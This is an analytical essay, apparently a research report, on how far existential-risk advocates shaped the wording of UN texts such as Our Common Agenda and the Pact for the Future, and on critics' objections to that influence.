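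The war in Ukraine had a more mixed effect. It reminded diplomats that nuclear war was possible, and the Simon Institute had hoped this would help its case. Yet negotiators weakened the Pact's nuclear language more than two years into the war. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told Lynch that shrinking budgets and security crises, including the invasion, had pushed UN members towards short-term thinking.

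ChatGPT is the clearest case of a shock changing what governments talked about. In September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, 39 speeches mentioned AI at the General Debate, the annual session in which leaders address the Assembly. Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) calls this a sharp rise on 2022 and attributes it mainly to ChatGPT. AI was still a minor subject, as digital technology of every kind took up 2.51 per cent of the debate's text. UN staff analysed 178 of the speeches and found that the top concerns were climate, development and peace, according to UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023).

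Even here, the shock of a popular chatbot does not explain everything. It led many leaders to worry about jobs, cheating and false information, but the claim that AI might cause extinction came from researchers and company heads. Guterres repeated a version of that claim within two weeks of their May 2023 statement. This is the best-dated example of advocates' language reaching a UN official, and Guterres's remark depended on both the chatbot and the statement.

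The claim did not take over the debate. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* (2023), a collection of transcripts, shows attitudes ranging from Israel's and Britain's calls for serious global action to Malta's complete dismissal. Its compiler sees "surprisingly strong support" for taking AI risk seriously, but the collection leaves out everyone who did not mention AI. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence at 2024 United Nations* (2024) reported that leaders were raising existential threats from AI alongside the digital divide, while wars, climate and development dominated the week.

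The word "existential" alarmed few delegations because they had already heard it often in climate diplomacy and had no reason to treat it as a philosopher's term. Three days after governments adopted the Pact, they held a high-level meeting on the existential threats posed by sea-level rise. In the United Nations' *Island nations unite at UN*, the president of Cabo Verde describes rising seas as a "catastrophe in the making" that will reach far beyond the islands. In *Informal Plenary on “Existential Threats of Sea-level Rise Amidst the Climate Crisis”*, New Zealand's ambassador, Schwalger, called climate change the greatest existential threat to the Pacific.

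Climate politics also did more than longtermism to spread the idea of duties to future generations. Eco-Business credits young climate activists, who used intergenerational justice to argue for urgent action, and the courts that ruled in favour of protecting future generations. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary accuses longtermists of presenting the fight for a liveable future as their own innovation when other movements had been engaged in it for much longer.

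The main cause therefore differs from text to text. The passages on existential risk in *Our Common Agenda* probably exist mainly because officials wanted a chapter on major risks and took advice from researchers. The sentence in the Pact most likely came from Guterres's own language, and decades of climate and nuclear diplomacy made it acceptable. The Declaration on Future Generations owes most to the environmental tradition. UN warnings about AI catastrophe depended on both the attention that ChatGPT drew and the idea of extinction, which the advocates supplied.

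The surviving evidence probably makes the advocates look more important than they were. Effective altruists publish plans, budgets and discussions of their own influence, while delegations seldom explain why they wanted particular wording. Much of what the advocates published was for funders or allies. In the same discussion as Ó hÉigeartaigh, Matt Boyd suggested that people who study risk had "finally leaned upon the UN in sufficient weight". He mentioned that his paper with Wilson had won a prize, but named no official who had read it. He also complained that this kind of policy advocacy rarely attracted funding.

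Officials' accounts have the opposite bias, especially after the FTX scandal. Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement is more credible than most because he made it before the scandal and was not asking for money. But he was still writing for a sympathetic audience, and his statement is too vague to link any particular meeting to any particular sentence in the texts.

### What scholars have measured

No published study appears to have measured the effect of existential risk researchers on a UN text. No one seems to have studied them at the UN as norm entrepreneurs either, which is political scientists' term for people who try to persuade states to accept a new standard of behaviour. The closest research examines the existential risk community itself, policymakers' views, or the wording of UN documents.

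For the fullest study of policymakers, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people from late 2019 through 2020, for 30 to 80 minutes each. The interviewees worked on AI or biotechnology policy for the UN, the European Commission, the British government, the US Congress, companies or non-governmental organisations. One thought talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within three to five years he could tell a general that he worked on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper".

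An interviewee with high-level UN experience said that people who master the language of a new issue early can steer the later discussion, but that one can "rarely make a difference" once governments have taken fixed positions. This fits the UN texts closely, since the researchers had the most effect on a report that officials wrote before the negotiations started. But Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and recommendations, and do not claim that the results apply to policymakers in general. Interviewees who write policy language for a living may also overrate its importance.

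*Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a paper by Haydn Belfield of CSER, uses a list of five conditions under which an epistemic community is likely to be influential. The list comes from the political scientist Mai'a Cross. Applied to existential risk at the UN, the conditions give a mixed picture:

- *The issue is uncertain and prominent.* This was true of pandemics from 2020 and of AI from 2023.
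- *The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.* They could reach Guterres's office and UNDRR. There is much less evidence that they could reach the ambassadors who ran the negotiations, although a CSER researcher spoke at one of the dialogues on the declaration.
- *Respected data exist, and the experts' goals suit the institution.* The data are poor, and even researchers in the field distrust its estimates of extinction. The goals suited UNDRR once its co-authors had rewritten them in the language of hazards.
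- *The experts act early, or in a technical phase.* They did so with *Our Common Agenda* and the hazards paper.
- *The experts are credible and more united than their rivals.* They agreed that extinction was worth preventing, but argued in public about the field's values.

Judging by this list, the researchers should have influenced Secretariat texts but had little effect on the final negotiations, which is roughly what happened. However, conditions are easy to fit to a known result, and Belfield was writing about campaigns on military AI and company ethics, not the UN. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), on talks about space debris, repeats earlier scholars' warning that studies of epistemic communities often assume experts have access to decisions when they may not.

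The main study of the AI safety community's culture is a 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found that close-knit networks and shared jargon gave a small group outsized influence on policy, and that the group risked thinking too much alike. Their research helps to explain how the community could present a consistent message, but it does not establish what UN drafters did with it.

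Boyd and Wilson's count is the only one of its kind so far, and it ends before *Our Common Agenda*. Someone could extend it with the data in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduced a searchable collection of General Debate speeches. The speeches are a good place to look for governments' priorities because governments don't have to negotiate what they say in them. A German diplomat called them "the most sovereign thing" a country does as a UN member.

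A search for "existential" would not be enough, however, because it would also find passages about rising seas, threats to particular states, and threats to the international order. For example, Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The 2022 United Nations General Debate* calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine an "existential challenge to the international security order". The researcher would have to read each passage and record whose existence was at stake. That would take a few weeks and could show whether the broader meaning spread after 2021, and in which countries' speeches.

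### From words to behaviour

The advocates influenced the wording of Secretariat texts. The best evidence is the UNDRR hazards paper, which the Simon Institute and CSER helped to write. There is good evidence that officials took advice from Ord on *Our Common Agenda*, and reasonable but not conclusive evidence that his advice changed the text.

The advocates had a small and mostly indirect effect on the wording of negotiated UN texts. If they influenced Guterres's report, and the report influenced the zero draft, they deserve some credit for the Pact's sentence on existential risks. Both influences are plausible, but nobody has documented the whole chain. The advocates' clearest success with governments was the Bletchley Declaration, which came from a summit whose host had quoted the extinction statement, but that success did not last beyond the first few summits.

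Of the new institutions, the UN's scientific panel on AI is the one that advocates most plausibly influenced. In July 2023, two years before governments created the panel, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed an expert commission on frontier AI. The paper said the commission might follow the UN climate panel's rule of being "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", and roughly the same rule now binds the AI panel. Bengio co-wrote the paper and now co-chairs the AI panel.

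That is suggestive, but the climate panel was an obvious model, and many people who were not concerned with extinction proposed copying it. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) credited the Global Digital Compact when she launched the accompanying dialogue. The advocates probably helped make the idea familiar, but it is hard to argue that the UN's AI panel depended on them. Governments dropped or left optional the institutions that would have dealt most directly with catastrophic risk or with people not yet born.

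There is no good evidence that any government has changed its behaviour on existential risk because of a UN text. The most systematic review of the Pact, the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026*, assesses 452 indicators from 40 of the Pact's 56 actions. More than half showed some progress, but an indicator can improve for reasons unrelated to the Pact. The Pact's sentence on existential risks has no indicator because it is not part of any action. The report also proposes ten flagship commitments for the 2028 review, including the AI panel but not the actions on nuclear weapons or complex global shocks.

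Governments have acted on these risks at home. In December 2022 the United States passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks, and Britain set up its AI taskforce in 2023. Both came before the Pact, so it cannot have caused them. They suggest that advocates who want a government to act may get further by lobbying it directly.

Some supporters reply that it is too early to judge. Thomas Hale, of the Oxford brief, expected *Our Common Agenda* to have its greatest effect as much through the agenda it set as through its specific reforms. SOIF, an organisation that promotes foresight, goes further in *Summit of the Future signals defining shift in global governance*, saying the declaration marks "a new norm" with 193 signatories. The declaration has no signatories, because the Assembly adopted it without a vote. If the norm existed, governments would probably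 cite it when they defend their policies, or at least look embarrassed when they ignore it. Hale's more modest view could still turn out to be right. Gowan was sceptical in 2022, when he told Lynch that people found the long term fascinating at a diplomatic dinner party but did not base their work on it the next morning.

### Who speaks for humanity

Cremer and Kemp object to the influence of existential risk researchers whether or not it achieved much. They call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection would be unlikely to produce. Most of the researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for much of the work. Cremer and Kemp cite Guterres's references to existential risk as an example of the field's growing influence.

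Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement, makes a stronger claim, telling Hayes (2023) for *Bizarre and Dangerous Utopian Ideology Has Quietly Taken Hold of Tech World* that a group of ideologies including longtermism had become "hugely influential". In the Taipei Times (2023), Torres called longtermist thinking "really dangerous" because the interests of trillions of imagined people could outweigh those of everyone alive. In *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres*, an employee of the Future of Humanity Institute replies that it is easy to exaggerate the movement's influence. The employee had an interest in the dispute, but the UN texts support the reply.

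Defenders also say that longtermists are not the only people concerned with survival. As finm and ab write, "every country cares about its continued existence". Cremer and Kemp largely accept this. They think most people would agree that humanity should avoid extinction, and note that philosophers who reject longtermism still oppose extinction for other reasons, such as the suffering it would involve. They object to the other values that come with the concept of existential risk.

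Public opinion partly supports both sides. Nathan and Hyams cite research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues suggesting that people do not regard human extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that some survive. Most people may want to prevent extinction without giving it the overriding priority that strong longtermists do. Guterres's report and the Pact do not give it that priority either.

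The UN's formal consultations do not look like a longtermist project. Guterres invited eight young fellows to inform his proposals on youth and future generations. According to *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), they came from Britain, India, Lebanon, Mexico, Nepal, St Lucia, Spain and Uganda. The UN's list of organisations that sent written comments on the declaration includes many youth groups, along with Indigenous and academic ones. Guterres's brief on the subject, *To Think and Act for Future Generations*, addresses questions that governments had asked, including how to balance duties to future people with duties to the living.

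Governments also kept the final say. They removed the claim that nuclear weapons themselves threaten humanity, and they took future generations' rights out of the declaration and the Emergency Platform out of the Pact. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, who had worked at a high level in the UN, complained of the "tenaciousness of member states" in holding on to mandates and money. A small network that had captured the UN would presumably have kept at least one of the institutions it wanted.

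This defence has two weaknesses. States did not have an equal say over the final texts, since the permanent members of the Security Council could block any change to the Charter, and nuclear-armed states had the most to gain from softer language on disarmament. Governments also mostly edit drafts that officials give them, so whoever influences the first draft has some power even if 193 states can change it later.

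The critics are most persuasive about texts that governments never negotiated. Unelected people wrote the UNDRR paper, but it names them and discloses who paid for the research. The annex to *Our Common Agenda* does not name the invited experts, and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not feel free to describe the contacts in public. An adviser's influence is easier to accept when people who disagree can read the advice and answer it. Guterres's office could have made that possible by publishing the experts' names and papers with the report.
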